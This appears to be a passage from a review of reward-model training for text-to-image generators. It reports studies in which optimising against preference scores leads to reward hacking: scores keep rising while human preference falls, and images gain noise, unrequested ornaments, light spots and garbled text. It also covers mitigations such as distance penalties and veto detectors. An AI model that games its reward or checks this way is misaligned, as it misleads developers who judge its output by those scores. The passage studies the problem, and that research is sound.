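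No human judges checked these gains. ArtifactReward and GPT-4o are both VLMs, so they may miss the same errors or penalize the same harmless features. Niu and colleagues found that the overall WISE score agreed with human judgements better than other automatic scores did, but this doesn't show how well the realism ratings track artifacts.

### More training, worse images

Xu and colleagues' experiments with ImageReward give human evidence both for and against training on preference scores. People ranked images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and several trained versions of it generated for 466 user prompts. They preferred the ReFL version to the original in 58.8% of comparisons. They followed the same ranking procedure as ImageReward's annotators, which put fidelity first in most cases where criteria conflicted, so an increase in obvious artifacts should have counted heavily against ReFL.

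Another method, RAFT, repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on its own highest-scoring images. After one round with ImageReward as the scorer, people preferred RAFT's images to those of the original generator 49.9% of the time. This fell to 30.9% after two rounds and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting and to the limited quality of the images RAFT trains on. A generator that learns repeatedly from its own output can also amplify its own mistakes, so the decline isn't solely a measure of what ImageReward misses.

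Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*, varied the strength of optimisation more systematically. They trained a consistency model, a generator that needs only a few steps, to maximise

reward − β × distance from the original generator

The distance statistically measures how much the generator's behaviour has changed. With a large β, the generator stays close to its starting point, where the reward model's predictions are more likely to be accurate. As β fell, actual human preference rose at first, though by less than the reward model predicted. It peaked at β = 10⁻⁴ and then declined, while the predicted preference kept rising. The resulting images were noisy despite their high scores.

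This is the most direct illustration of reward hacking in these studies, but Shekhar and Zhang don't explain how they measured actual preference for this curve. Their separate user study, with ten participants and 300 pairs of images, compared their best models with an earlier method. Their automatic scores for generators trained on HPS v2 show a related pattern:

| Generator | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score |
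|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.005 | 21.181 | 0.023 | 0.254 |
| HPS v2, no distance penalty | 6.538 | 21.288 | 0.298 | 0.247 |
| HPS v2, with a distance penalty | 6.394 | 21.690 | 0.651 | 0.263 |

Training without the penalty gives the highest aesthetic score, but lower CLIP, PickScore and ImageReward scores than training with it. The CLIP score ends below its starting value. PickScore and ImageReward still end above their starting values, so a developer who looked only at those two scores might conclude that the unpenalised training had worked.

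Reward models may also become less useful as the generator changes. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that the spread of HPSv3 scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during training as the images became more alike. The paper interprets this as HPSv3 losing its ability to distinguish quality, although similar images should get similar scores. It describes 212,000 preference pairs collected to train a replacement, with separate labels for text-following and aesthetic quality. Aesthetic quality here includes correct anatomy and the absence of obvious artifacts, so the new labels still don't separate errors from beauty.

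Another option is to update the reward model as the generator improves. *The Image as Its Own Reward* trains the two together, using reference images as examples of good output. This is meant to make it harder for the generator to exploit a fixed weakness in the reward model.

### Ornaments, light spots and garbled text

Ma and colleagues compared ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and HPSv3 as rewards for training Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a version of GRPO for 300 iterations. They report that all four improved the images, but that HPS v2 led the generator to add meaningless accessories, objects the prompt hadn't mentioned and decorative light spots. Training with HPSv3 resulted in fewer of these additions, more natural colours and fewer distortions.

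This comparison comes from HPSv3's own developers and consists of example images, with no counts or blind ratings. The saturated images in Hong and colleagues' study make the general tendency of HPS v2 more credible, but they don't show that HPSv3 avoids it. The additions also include different kinds of faults, since a well-drawn necklace that nobody asked for is an alignment error and a stray spot of light is closer to an artifact. Ban and colleagues also measured a loss of prompt following when HPSv3 was used as a reward.

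Stronger generators can deteriorate too. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports experiments on FLUX.2-dev in which Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained version with the original. Ties count as half a win in these figures:

| Training reward | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIPScore, with object and text checks in some stages | 29.0% |
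| Prompt checklist only | 36.6% |
| PickScore only | 46.1% |
| A new preference model trained on about 5 million votes | 50.7% |
| The new preference model, a checklist and a penalty for unwanted additions | 64.2% |

Training on either preference model alone also made images less faithful to the prompt, and this worsened as training continued. A second judge, GPT-5.4, put PickScore at 51.7% and the new preference model at 41.7%, reversing the first judge's order. Both judges rated the generator worse after training on the prompt checklist alone. Hong and colleagues similarly got flat, simple images from training with the detector and ORM.

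The researchers then examined 205 failures of the best version trained on the combined reward. The two recurring faults were garbled text that nobody had requested and a drift towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style. The garbled text, an artifact in the ordinary sense, appeared even though the reward already included checks for following the prompt and for unwanted additions.

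One study added a detector for each fault. If a detector finds a fault, it cancels any positive preference reward for that image, and otherwise it has no effect. This veto gave a win rate of 63.5% with the new preference model, compared with 52.6% when passing the detectors earned a reward. With PickScore, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. A possible reason is that training can increase an extra reward at the expense of other goals, and the veto adds no such reward.

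The detectors changed the kind of improvement more than its size. The version with the veto won about as often as the one without it, but clean text accounted for 9% of its wins instead of 3%. Averaging the weights of the two versions raised the win rate to 66.0%. In blind votes by users of a public leaderboard, the averaged generator scored 69 rating points higher than the original FLUX.2-dev, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The leaderboard test didn't include a version trained on preference alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the added checks.
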